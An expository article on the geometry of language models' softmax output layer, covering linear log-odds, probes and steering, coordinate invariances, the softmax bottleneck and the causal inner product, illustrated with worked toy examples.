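# Concept geometry in the softmax output layer of language models

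## How the output layer turns a vector into token probabilities

A large language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The network computes a vector, which is a long list of numbers, from the text so far. Its last step, the output layer, turns that vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The many earlier layers are hard to follow because each one mixes and transforms the previous layer's output. The output layer is a single explicit formula, so anyone who has the vector and the layer's weights can calculate exactly how changing the vector changes the probabilities.

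Much interpretability research, which tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs, relies on the linear representation hypothesis. This is the idea that a network represents a concept, such as a person's gender or the language of a text, as a direction in its vector space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. The phrase can mean that king and queen differ by roughly the same vector as man and woman, that a linear measurement can detect the concept in the network's state, or that adding a vector can change the concept in the output. The best-known proofs connecting these claims start from the output-layer formula, so, as Lee and colleagues stress, they cover only the vector that enters the output layer, not the layers before it.

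Concept geometry is the study of how such directions lie relative to one another, including which are at right angles and which nearly coincide, and of how far apart two states of the network are. These comparisons require a rule for measuring lengths and angles. Researchers disagree about whether the output layer determines such a rule and, if so, which one, and the formula shows why they can disagree.

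### The softmax formula

Call the vector that reaches the output layer the context vector, λ. It is the final vector the model computes from the text so far, and it changes with every new token. Each token y also has a vector of its own, with as many coordinates as λ. This is its unembedding vector, γ_y, which the model learns in training and which then stays the same whatever the text. (Papers often call λ an "embedding", which invites confusion with the vectors at the network's input end.)

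Multiply λ and γ_y coordinate by coordinate, add up the products, and the result is their dot product, γ_y·λ. This number is the token's logit, its raw score. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so they cannot serve as probabilities. The softmax function repairs this by taking the exponential of each logit, which is always positive, and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

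P(y | λ) = exp(γ_y·λ) / Σ exp(γ_y′·λ)

The sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. It is convenient to move the denominator up into the exponent:

P(y | λ) = exp(γ_y·λ − A(λ)), where A(λ) = log Σ exp(γ_y′·λ)

The term A(λ) is the log-normaliser (all logarithms here are natural). For a given context, it has the same value for every token and makes the probabilities sum to one.

In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) work with Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. They report that it has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens and vectors with about 2,000 coordinates. They also point out that the same formula appears in the attention mechanism inside language models and in CLIP, a system that matches captions with images. In CLIP, the caption supplies λ and each candidate image supplies a γ.

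An example with three tokens and two-dimensional vectors shows how the output layer works. Park and colleagues use the context "He is my", which a model might continue with "father". Changing the gender should replace "father" with "mother", while "friend" is unrelated to the change. In this example, the three tokens have the vectors below, and the context vector is λ = (−2, 1).

| Token | Unembedding vector | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
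|---|---|---|---|---|
| father | (−1, 1) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.936 |
| mother | (1, 1) | −1 | 0.37 | 0.017 |
| friend | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.047 |

The logit of father, for instance, is (−1)(−2) + (1)(1) = 3. The exponentials of the three logits add up to 21.45, so A(λ) = log 21.45, or about 3.07, and each token's probability is its exponential divided by 21.45. Friend has the zero vector, so its logit is 0 in every context. Its probability is exp(−A(λ)), which is never zero and changes only when the logits of the other two tokens change.

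### Odds that change in a straight line

Take any two tokens a and b and ask how much likelier a is than b. The ratio P(a)/P(b) is the odds of a over b. In its logarithm the log-normaliser appears once with each sign and drops out:

log [P(a | λ) / P(b | λ)] = (γ_a·λ − A(λ)) − (γ_b·λ − A(λ)) = (γ_a − γ_b)·λ

The log-odds of any two tokens a and b are an exactly linear function of the context vector λ and do not depend on the other quarter of a million tokens. Moving λ in the direction γ_a − γ_b raises the log-odds of a over b by an amount that depends only on the size of the step, not on where λ started. Moving λ at right angles to that direction does not change these log-odds.

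In the example, γ_mother − γ_father = (2, 0), so the log-odds of mother over father are twice the first coordinate of λ and don't depend on the second. Increasing the first coordinate by 1 adds 2 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4.

| λ | father | mother | friend | Log-odds, mother over father |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 1) | 0.936 | 0.017 | 0.047 | −4 |
| (−1, 1) | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.107 | −2 |
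| (0, 1) | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.155 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.107 | 0.787 | 0.107 | 2 |
| (2, 1) | 0.017 | 0.936 | 0.047 | 4 |

The last column rises in equal steps, but the probabilities change unevenly. The probability of "father" falls by 0.15 in the first step and by 0.36 in the second. The probability of "friend" more than triples by the midpoint and then returns to its starting value, even though its logit stays at 0, because A(λ) changes. In the formula log P(y | λ) = γ_y·λ − A(λ), the first term is linear in λ, so every departure from a straight line comes from the log-normaliser A(λ).

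Moving λ vertically to (−2, 3) gives logits of 5 for father, 1 for mother and 0 for friend. The log-odds of mother over father are still −4, but the probability of friend drops from 0.047 to 0.007. In this example, the first coordinate separates father from mother and the second separates both parents from friend, but with a real vocabulary we aren't told what each coordinate represents.

Gender covers more than the choice between father and mother, so it would be useful if many pairs of tokens shared a direction. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) defines a concept as any factor of variation that one can change in isolation. It uses counterfactual pairs to specify each concept. These are pairs of tokens that differ only in that concept, such as father and mother, king and queen, or the French roi and reine. If the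 differences γ_queen − γ_king and γ_mother − γ_father point the same way, then by the identity above, the log-odds of the two pairs are proportional in every context. For example, if the first difference is 1.5 times as long as the second, any change in λ that adds 2 to the log-odds of mother over father adds 3 to those of queen over king. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves the converse: if the log-odds of two pairs are proportional in all contexts, their difference vectors are parallel, apart from any components that never affect a logit. So one could in principle detect parallel differences from the model's predictions alone.

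### Reading a concept and changing it

A probe is a direction β whose dot product with λ measures how strongly a concept is expressed. The usual form, taken from logistic regression, gives the probability of the concept as σ(β·λ + b), where b is a constant offset and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. For the pair father and mother, the perfect probe is β = (2, 0) with b = 0, and it needs no fitting. At λ = (−2, 1) its value is σ(−4), about 0.018, which is the probability of mother given that the next token is one of the two. When there are hundreds of pairs whose differences align only roughly, researchers have to estimate a probe. They fit one to examples, or take the average λ over contexts like "She is the" and subtract the average over contexts like "He is the".

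Steering means changing a model's internal vector to change a concept in its output. The simplest way to steer at the output layer is to add a multiple of the probe β to the vector λ, which gives λ + tβ. The table above shows this for β = (2, 0), with t increasing from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.5.

To judge what a change of λ did to the prediction, one needs a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The standard choice is the KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler:

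KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

The KL divergence is zero when P and Q agree and positive otherwise, and it is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is not symmetric. If P is the prediction at (−2, 1) and Q is the prediction at (0, 1), then KL(P ‖ Q) is 0.63 nats and KL(Q ‖ P) is 1.20 nats. KL(Q ‖ P) is larger because Q gives "mother" a probability of 0.42 while P gives it only 0.017, and the divergence is large when the second distribution gives very low probability to a token that is likely under the first.

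Off-target change is any change in the prediction other than the intended change of concept. Park and colleagues make this precise by merging each counterfactual pair into one block. Father and mother become "parent", friend stays as it is, and the off-target distribution is the distribution over the blocks. At (−2, 1) it gives parent 0.953 and friend 0.047. An ideal intervention on gender would move probability from father to mother without changing either figure. At (0, 1) they are 0.845 and 0.155, so the move to the midpoint also shifted probability from parent to friend. Of the 0.63 nats in KL(P ‖ Q), about 0.57 come from the intended shift within the pair and 0.06 from the shift to friend.

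### Two changes that no output can reveal

The coordinates of λ and γ, which we have treated as given so far, are partly arbitrary. There are two ways to rewrite all of a model's vectors without changing any token's probability in any context.

The first is to add the same vector c to every unembedding vector. This adds c·λ to each logit and to A(λ), and the two cancel. The output therefore depends only on differences between unembedding vectors, as the log-odds identity implied. In the example, father and mother, (−1, 1) and (1, 1), are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Adding (0, 1) to all three tokens gives (−1, 2) and (1, 2), with a cosine of 0.6. Adding (0, −1) instead gives (−1, 0) and (1, 0), which point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1. Cosine is commonly used to measure how similar two words are. By that measure, father and mother are unrelated in the first model,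 fairly similar in the second and opposites in the third, even though all three models make the same predictions for any text.

The second change applies an invertible matrix M (one whose effect another matrix can undo) to every context vector and its inverse transpose, M⁻ᵀ, to every unembedding vector. The matrices cancel inside the dot product:

(M⁻ᵀγ)·(Mλ) = γᵀM⁻¹Mλ = γ·λ

Suppose M halves the first coordinate. The context vector (−2, 1) becomes (−1, 1), and the first coordinate of each unembedding vector doubles, so father is now (−2, 1) and mother is (2, 1). The logits are still 3, −1 and 0, but this time the differences between tokens change. The vector from father to mother grows from 2 units long to 4, and the angle between it and the vector from father to friend shrinks from 45 degrees to about 27. The angles between context vectors can change too. The context vectors (−2, 1) and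 (2, 1), which predict father and mother respectively with equal confidence, had a cosine of −0.6 and now have a cosine of 0.

Under a mild condition, a model's output probabilities determine its vectors only up to a shift and an invertible matrix. This follows from a known result that Marconato and colleagues restate. Suppose two models have vectors of the same dimension and give the same probabilities in all contexts. Suppose also that in one of them the context vectors span the whole space, and so do the differences between unembedding vectors. Then some invertible matrix M relates the context vectors of the two models, and its inverse transpose relates their token differences. The toy example meets the requirement on tokens, since the differences (−1, 1) and (1, 1) span the plane.

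Raw cosines and lengths can change even when the logits stay the same. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019) explains, for an older generation of word vectors, that rotations preserve both and that scaling all the vectors by one factor preserves the cosines. Most invertible matrices preserve neither. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) inserted such a matrix into a small network that classifies handwritten digits and compensated for it in the next layer. No logit moved by more than about 0.000015, which is rounding error, while the cosines between the network's hidden vectors moved by 0.13 on average. The same algebra applies to language models.

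Training may still fix the coordinates even though the model's behaviour does not. Park and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, argue that training leaves them open too, because the training objective depends on the vectors only through the softmax probabilities. But developers commonly add a penalty on large weights, and that penalty does depend on whether M is applied. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied linear models simple enough to solve by hand. In some of these models the cosines were not even unique, and in others the penalty determined them, though nobody had intended it to. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) draws a more hopeful lesson from the same work, arguing that cosines become meaningful if training forces all the vectors to have length one, because this removes the freedom to stretch some coordinates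 and shrink others. That seems right as far as it goes. A cosine between two vectors may carry information about a trained model, but anyone who relies on it needs a justification beyond the softmax formula.

### What should count as close

The open question, then, is when two context vectors, or two concepts, count as close.

Even without a change of coordinates, the Euclidean distance between two context vectors can be a poor guide to how much their predictions differ. In the toy example, (−6, 8) and (−8, 8) are two units apart, and both give father a probability above 0.9999. The vectors (−1, 1) and (1, 1) are also two units apart, but one favours father as strongly as the other favours mother. Park and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, instead treat two context vectors as close when they produce similar distributions. They measure this closeness with the output Fisher matrix, which describes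 how much a small step in the context vector λ changes the prediction and varies from one context to the next.

Gender and language can vary independently, as in king, queen, roi and reine. Park and colleagues (2024) look for a single way to measure angles, the causal inner product, under which such concepts are at right angles in every context. Without choosing a way to measure angles, Marconato and colleagues ask which linear properties, if they hold in one model, hold in all models with the same output. Any statement about angles that a matrix M can make false fails that test. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, accepts that behaviour doesn't single out a coordinate system for a model's internal vectors, but holds that the space of output distributions has a natural distance, and that one can use it to define a distance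 between the vectors that produced them.

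## Which distributions the output layer can and cannot produce

The output layer of Gemma-3-4B turns fewer than 3,000 numbers into about 262,000 probabilities, so it cannot produce most distributions over its vocabulary, whatever the earlier layers compute. Some of its limits follow from the softmax formula alone, while others depend on where training puts the unembedding vectors.

### The softmax bottleneck

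Take n contexts and write their context vectors as the rows of a matrix Λ, which has n rows and d columns. Write the unembedding vectors of all V tokens as the rows of a second matrix, Γ. The product ΛΓᵀ then holds every logit, with one row per context and one column per token. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows of which none is a weighted sum of the others. A product never has a higher rank than either factor, and Λ has only d columns, so the logits have rank at most d. To get log-probabilities, subtract A(λ) from every entry in the row for λ:

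log P = ΛΓᵀ − a1ᵀ

Here a is the column of log-normalisers and 1 is a column of ones. The subtracted part has rank 1 because each of its rows is a multiple of a row of ones. The matrix of log-probabilities therefore has rank at most d + 1, however many contexts and tokens it covers.

*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) showed that if the matrix of a language's true log-probabilities has rank above d + 1, every model with d-dimensional vectors predicts the wrong probabilities for at least one context, no matter how powerful its earlier layers are. The paper hypothesized that natural language has a rank this high.

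In the toy example, with three tokens and two dimensions, the limit is 3 and rules nothing out. A fourth token changes that. Give "relative" the vector (0, 0.7), which is 0.35 times father plus 0.35 times mother plus 0.3 times friend. Those weights add up to 1, so the log-normaliser fits the same pattern and the relation carries over to the log-probabilities in every context:

log P(relative) = 0.35 log P(father) + 0.35 log P(mother) + 0.3 log P(friend)

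At λ = (−2, 1), "relative" has a probability of 0.086, and the probability of "father" falls from 0.936 to 0.856. No choice of λ can raise the probability of "relative" without changing the ratios among the other three probabilities. Gemma-3-4B has roughly 260,000 independent constraints of this kind.

A model that cannot produce a distribution exactly can still come very close to it. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token in every context its correct probability, to any accuracy and for any vocabulary. If the unembedding vectors lie at different points on a circle and λ points towards one token's vector, that token's probability rises from 1/V towards 1 as λ grows from zero, so some length of λ gives the right value. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and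 Jacobs, 2026) extends this result to the m most likely tokens, with bounds showing that even a random unembedding matrix can get their probabilities right for rather large m. The errors should then fall mainly on unlikely tokens. They matter less for text generation than for the study of concepts, because changing a concept often requires a token that was unlikely before the change, as *mother* was at 0.017.

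Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, tested whether the limit on rank explains the errors of real models, using Pythia, an open family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Izzo counted which tokens followed each of about 84,000 strings in the training data. Izzo then fitted logits of rank 2,560, the width of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, directly to those counts, choosing a vector freely for every string and every token. The fit came much closer to the counts than any trained Pythia model did, including the largest. On this sample, at least, the output layer could represent better predictions than the rest of the model produced. Izzo cautions that training involves about 300 billion predictions, and that nobody knows whether such a low rank would still be enough as the sample grows.

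Trained models also have more structure than the formula requires. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, paired up to 10,000 text openings with as many continuations and recorded the logits that followed each pair. Each continuation contributes a block of rank at most d, but the formula doesn't require the blocks to share any structure. The singular values of the whole table, which measure how much each further independent direction contributes, fell off as a power law. In the open model OLMo-7b, the i-th value was roughly proportional to i^−0.536. In an untrained OLMo-1b, the values fell more slowly, as i^−0.374.

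If the exponent is above 0.5, some fixed rank achieves any chosen accuracy, however large the table grows. Below 0.5, the rank needed for high accuracy grows in proportion to the table. The exponent of 0.536 is only slightly above this threshold. If the power law continued indefinitely at that exponent, capturing half of the table's total squared size would take a rank of about 9,000, and capturing nine tenths would take a rank in the tens of trillions.

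Golowich and colleagues' use of this structure to generate text is more persuasive. They expressed a target prompt's logits as a weighted sum of the logits from other prompts, then generated text from that sum without querying the model on the target again. Even when the other prompts were nonsense made of shuffled tokens, the predictions were closer to the model's own, in KL divergence, than those of an earlier training checkpoint. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) defines an exact version of this property, in which the row of logits for any prompt is a weighted sum of the rows for a small, fixed set of prompts.

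The bottleneck also affects training. At the output, the gradient has one number per vocabulary token, which measures how the loss would change if that token's logit changed. To reach the earlier layers, the gradient passes back through the unembedding matrix, which reduces it from V numbers to d. Across five model families, Godey and Artzi found that the component lost in this step is 95 to 99% as long as the full gradient. The lost and surviving components are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the full gradient, and the surviving component is still 14 to 31% as long as the original.

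Godey and Artzi then trained eight 2-billion-parameter models that were identical except for the rank of the output layer, which ranged from 32 to 4,096. The rank-4,096 model needed about 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the rank-32 model had after 11 billion. Lowering the rank limits both what a model can express and what its gradient can carry, so this comparison doesn't show which limit slowed training. A second experiment separated the two by using an artificial language where each text repeats a single symbol, for which a near-perfect solution provably exists at any vocabulary size. A transformer with 576-dimensional vectors learned the language easily with 1,024 symbols but failed with 131,072 at every learning rate they tried. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) accordingly lists two softmax bottlenecks, one on expression and one on optimisation.

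All this assumes a single unembedding vector per token. *MultiHashFormer* (Xue, Yamaguchi and Aletras, 2026) instead describes a model that predicts each token as a short sequence of codes, one code at a time. At 1 billion parameters, it scored 35.8 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, against 30.4 for a standard model. Such a model has no γ_y, so neither the bound of d + 1 nor the concept geometry built on γ_y applies to it as it stands.

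### Tokens that can never rank first

The relation between "relative" and the other three tokens also limits how high "relative" can rank. A weighted average can't exceed its largest input, so in every context at least one of "father", "mother" and "friend" is at least as likely as "relative".

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. In the example, it is the triangle with father, mother and friend at its corners, and relative lies inside. A token can be the single most likely one for some λ exactly when its vector is a corner of the hull. For each corner, there is a direction in which its vector extends further than all the others, and a long enough λ in that direction brings the token's probability arbitrarily close to 1. Any vector that isn't a corner is a weighted average of corners, so, as with relative, at least one corner's token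 is always at least as likely.

The probability of *relative* peaks at 0.25, at about λ = (0, 0.15), where *father* and *mother* get 0.26 each. *Relative* can never rank last either. Only 12 of the 24 possible orderings of the four tokens occur, and *relative* is second or third in all of them. Moving its vector to (0, 1.2) would make it a corner, so it could rank first or last. The changes of coordinates from the previous section would not make it a corner, because a shift or an invertible matrix moves the triangle and everything in it together. Being a corner is therefore a property of the model's predictions, unlike a cosine, which depends on the choice of coordinates.

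Demeter and colleagues drew attention to such tokens in 2020. They found evidence in small language models that words inside the hull lost probability to others, though the effect began to fade as they raised the dimension to 200. Their test was approximate. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, built an exact one. Token y can rank first only if some λ satisfies

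(γ_y − γ_y′)·λ > 0 for every other token y′

and a standard linear-programming solver can decide whether such a λ exists. (If the output layer adds a constant to each token's logit, the inequalities include those constants.) The solver is slow, so Grivas and colleagues first try a shortcut. They start at λ = γ_y and, whenever another token ranks higher, reflect λ across the boundary between the two. Most tokens soon reach first place this way, and only the stragglers go to the solver.

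They checked 150 models and found tokens that could never rank first in 13, all of them translation systems. The tokens were mostly rare, noisy vocabulary entries. None of the 7 language models had any. These models had between 256 and 1,024 dimensions. A vector is less likely to fall inside the hull when there are more dimensions, and more likely when the vocabulary is larger, so the count suggests that such tokens are rare in current models, but any particular model could still have them. The hull is more of a practical obstacle for dual steering, because dual steering moves the probability-weighted average of the unembedding vectors, and that average can never leave the hull.

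### What the final normalisation does

So far λ could be any vector. In most current models it can't, because the network rescales its final internal state, h, before handing it to the output layer. One common method, RMSNorm, divides h by the root mean square of its coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain g_i:

λ_i = g_i h_i / √((1/d) Σ h_j²)

RMSNorm divides each vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which puts all the vectors on a sphere of radius √d. The gains then stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid. LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates first, which removes one more dimension, and may add a fixed offset at the end.

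Suppose the normalisation in the toy example gives every λ a length of √5, so that λ always lies on a circle around the origin. The vectors (−2, 1) and (2, 1) are on this circle, but their midpoint, (0, 1), is not. No text could therefore lead the model to the midpoint, although a researcher who edits λ directly can set it to that value. With the original three tokens, father's probability never exceeds about 0.94 on the circle. If the logits have no added constants, the normalisation doesn't change which tokens can rank first, because ranking then depends only on the direction of λ, and the circle includes every direction.

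The normalisation gives the network a way to change its confidence without favouring any token. If h has a third coordinate and every token has a zero there, that coordinate contributes nothing directly to any logit. With h = (−2, 1, 0), father has a probability of 0.936, as before. With h = (−2, 1, 3.87), the state is twice as long, so the normalisation halves it to restore its length to √5. The logits change from 3, −1 and 0 to 1.5, −0.5 and 0. Father drops to 0.736 and friend rises to 0.164, but the ranking stays the same.

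Real networks do something similar. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo et al., 2024) describes neurons that write mostly into directions the unembedding matrix maps close to zero, and that make the prediction more or less spread out through the final normalisation. So a direction that has almost no effect when added to λ can change the whole distribution when added to h. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) links signals in such directions to attention sinks, which are tokens that draw much attention regardless of their content.

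The ellipsoid also defines a measure of length under which all context vectors are equally long. This measure comes from the architecture, not the softmax formula, and nothing so far suggests that the geometry of concepts follows it.

### How training shapes the unembedding matrix

Many models, including Google's Gemma family, use the same matrix for the vectors of the tokens they read and the unembedding vectors of the tokens they might predict. This is called weight tying, and it saves a lot of space in small models. In the smallest Pythia model that Izzo tested, which doesn't use weight tying, the two matrices hold about 73% of all parameters. Weight tying is also a concern for concept geometry, because the unembedding vectors' role as inputs might partly shape their arrangement.

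Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, compared tied models with similar untied ones. They measured the average cosine between two models' vectors for the same tokens, first without alignment, then after the best rotation, and finally after the best linear map.

| Tied model | Untied matrix compared with it | As they stand | After rotation | After linear map |
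|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Output matrix of OLMo-1B-0724 | 0.014 | 0.669 | 0.719 |
| OLMo-1B | Input matrix of OLMo-1B-0724 | 0.001 | 0.420 | 0.525 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | Output matrix of Pythia-2.8B | 0.001 | 0.507 | 0.637 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | Input matrix of Pythia-2.8B | 0.000 | 0.376 | 0.507 |

The shared matrix looks more like an output matrix in both comparisons. The near-zero cosines in the third column are expected if separate training runs settle on unrelated coordinates. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the two OLMo runs used different versions of their training data. But Lopardo and colleagues also offer an explanation, which is that the shared matrix receives much larger gradients from the output side than from the input side early in training. Even in the untied OLMo model, the output vectors moved further from their starting values than the input vectors did, with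 average cosines of 0.56 and 0.87 after 20,000 steps. When Lopardo and colleagues scaled up the input gradients during training, the shared matrix's bias toward the output matrix shrank.

Tying the input and output matrices makes the early layers less effective. Lopardo and colleagues trained a linear readout of each layer to approximate the model's final prediction. At the input layer, the readout's KL divergence from that prediction was about 9.2 bits in the tied OLMo model and 7.0 in the untied one. The result is good news for the study of output geometry, because the shared matrix in a tied model is mainly an output matrix.

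Tying may also affect raw cosines. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, measured the cosines between all pairs of input vectors in dozens of open models and took the mean plus two standard deviations as a cut-off for incidental similarity, which Guha describes as a rule of thumb. The models fell into two groups, one with cut-offs below 0.1 and the other with cut-offs above 0.2. In the second group, mean cosines were typically between 0.1 and 0.9, and nearly all the models were tied. Guha takes the high cosines as a sign that these models don't keep their token vectors nearly orthogonal. In a tied model, however, high cosines may partly reflect a vector that all the tokens share, which doesn't affect the output probabilities.

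Researchers have also hoped to judge a model's quality from its unembedding matrix. To test whether this works, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models for *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*. The models had 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embeddings. They trained the models on 8 to 128 billion tokens and varied the batch size, learning rate and weight decay (the penalty on large weights). They mainly looked at effective rank, which measures how evenly the matrix spreads its size across directions.

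The best models tended to have a high effective rank, but effective rank did not reliably predict how well an individual model performed. Among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, effective rank ranged from 40 to 80% of the maximum. Larger batches raised effective rank without reliably improving the model, and weaker weight decay lowered it with no consistent effect on performance. Earlier work had argued that small Pythia models get worse late in training because of low effective rank. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter model with Pythia's configuration except for the arrangement of its attention layers. The model didn't get worse, and its effective rank didn't fall. Another run, with less data and smaller batches, ended with a much lower effective rank and still didn't get worse.

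The largest of these models is tiny by current standards, so the hyperparameter effects may differ in larger models. The loose link between effective rank and performance is less surprising, since an invertible change of coordinates can change the effective rank of Γ without changing any prediction.

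## One fixed inner product for every context

The idea that concepts might be directions first came from work on word vectors. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues learned one fixed vector per word from large amounts of text, and found that king minus man plus woman is close to queen. It was then natural to call the difference between woman and man the gender direction. A language model has two sets of vectors, one for tokens and one for contexts, so its gender direction could be a difference between tokens, such as γ_queen − γ_king, or a difference between contexts, such as the λ of "She is the" minus the λ of "He is the". The softmax formula doesn't force these two differences to point the same way.

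Park and colleagues (2024) define both directions, prove what each one does, and look for an inner product (a rule for measuring lengths and angles) that converts one into the other. If they are right, a single flat geometry is enough to read and steer concepts at the output layer in every context. Lee and colleagues class this work as the causal version of the linear representation hypothesis. They observe that a substantial share of papers assume the hypothesis to justify using a linear tool. The 2024 definitions are stricter than such an assumption because a particular concept can fail to meet them.

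### Concepts as sets of word pairs

In this framework, a concept W is a hidden variable that depends on the context and influences the next token. Park and colleagues consider only concepts with two values and order those values, so male⇒female and female⇒male are opposite directions. They assume that the value can be identified from the token, so "king" is always male. This lets them define a concept by its counterfactual pairs.

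W has an unembedding direction, γ̄_W, if the difference within every counterfactual pair (a, b) is a positive multiple of it:

γ_b − γ_a = α γ̄_W, with α > 0

The length α can vary from pair to pair, but the direction can't. Putting this into the log-odds identity gives

log [P(b | λ) / P(a | λ)] = α γ̄_W·λ

so the unembedding direction is a probe that works for every pair of the concept. Park and colleagues regard it as an ideal probe. If French text were disproportionately about men, a gender probe fitted to examples could learn to respond to French. The unembedding direction has no such leak, because it comes from pairs that differ only in gender.

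Steering one concept requires defining which other concepts should stay the same. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values exists. For example, gender and English⇒French are separable because king, queen, roi and reine cover all four combinations. No word is both French and Russian, so English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not separable.

Now take two contexts such as "He is the monarch of England, " and "She is the monarch of England, ". The second should make female words likelier and, for every concept Z separable from gender, leave the probability of Z given the gender alone. If the differences λ₁ − λ₀ between all such pairs of contexts point the same way, that common direction is the steering direction, λ̄_W. Writing both conditions as log-odds turns them into two statements about dot products:

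λ̄_W·γ̄_W > 0, and λ̄_W·γ̄_Z = 0 for every Z separable from W

Adding cλ̄_W to any context vector therefore raises the log-odds of queen over king as c grows, but doesn't change the log-odds of roi over king.

This guarantee covers only the odds within a set like king, queen, roi and reine, so it excludes a token such as "friend" in the earlier example, which has no gender but tripled in probability halfway from father to mother. It also keeps the share of French constant only among male words and among female words separately, so the overall share can change. If those shares are 10% and 30%, a step that turns an almost certainly male prediction into an almost certainly female one raises the overall share of French from about 10% to about 30%. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), which builds on the same framework, states a stronger requirement that the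 theorem doesn't guarantee in general, namely that steering one attribute leaves the probability of another unchanged.

### From right angles to an inner product

Steering directions are hard to find from prompts, because few pairs of prompts differ in exactly one concept. Pairs of words that do are much easier to collect, and the causal inner product is a way to compute steering directions from them.

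A small example shows the problem it solves. Suppose the vocabulary consists of four tokens:

| Token | Unembedding vector |
|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) |
| queen | (2, 0) |
| roi | (1, 1) |
| reine | (3, 1) |

The gender difference is (2, 0) in both languages and the language difference is (1, 1) for both genders, so each concept has an unembedding direction. The two directions are 45 degrees apart. Adding a multiple of the gender direction to λ therefore also makes the output more French. The step (1, −1) avoids this:

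| Step added to λ | Change in log-odds, queen over king | Change in log-odds, roi over king |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 0 |

Park and colleagues define a causal inner product as any inner product under which the unembedding directions of separable concepts are at right angles. Every inner product has the form ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀQv for some symmetric positive definite matrix Q. If the inner product is causal, Qγ̄_W has a positive dot product with γ̄_W and a zero dot product with γ̄_Z for every concept Z separable from W. These are the two conditions on the steering direction λ̄_W. When the unembedding directions of W and the concepts separable from it span the whole space, only one direction meets both conditions, so multiplying γ̄_W, which is used to read the concept, by Q gives λ̄_W, which is used to change it, up to scale.

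One could find Q by collecting enough concepts and solving for the matrix that makes all the separable ones perpendicular. In Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, whose vectors have 4,096 coordinates, that would take thousands of concepts, each with a reliable direction. Park and colleagues avoid this by assuming that, for separable concepts W and Z, the values λ̄_W·γ and λ̄_Z·γ are independent when γ is the vector of a token picked uniformly at random from the vocabulary. For example, learning that such a token is French tells us very little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The proof needs only that the two values are uncorrelated.

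Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, with every token counted once. Take 4,096 concepts, all separable from one another, scale their unembedding directions to length one under Q, and make them the columns of a matrix G. Being perpendicular with length one means GᵀQG = I, hence Q⁻¹ = GGᵀ. The steering directions are the columns of QG, and since they give uncorrelated values, GᵀQΣQG is a diagonal matrix. Substituting for Q gives

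Σ = G D⁻¹ Gᵀ

for some diagonal D with positive entries. If D is the identity, the right-hand side is GGᵀ, which is Q⁻¹, and so Q = Σ⁻¹. The estimate is the inverse of the vocabulary's covariance:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀΣ⁻¹v and λ̄_W = Σ⁻¹γ̄_W

Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing D and use the identity for convenience. A different D changes lengths and the angles between concepts that aren't separable, but it only rescales the steering directions of the concepts in G.

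In the four-token example, Σ has rows (1.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 5). Multiplying the gender difference (2, 0) by this inverse gives (2, −2), twice the clean step from the table. The angle between gender and language becomes 90 degrees.

The example works because the vocabulary is balanced, with each gender equally common in each language. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so it has no vector of its own. If the same happened to "reine" in the toy vocabulary, the three remaining tokens would give an angle of 60 degrees, and the estimated steering direction would be (1, 0), which also changes the probability of French. With 32,000 tokens, a single missing word hardly matters, but a systematic imbalance could.

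Unlike raw cosines, angles under the estimated inner product stay the same when a model's vectors are rewritten without changing its outputs. Adding the same vector to every unembedding vector doesn't change Σ. If an invertible matrix B turns each γ into Bγ, then Σ⁻¹ becomes B⁻ᵀΣ⁻¹B⁻¹, and the product (Bu)ᵀB⁻ᵀΣ⁻¹B⁻¹(Bv) still equals uᵀΣ⁻¹v. I think this is the best argument for the view, because it supplies the justification that the Euclidean cosine lacked.

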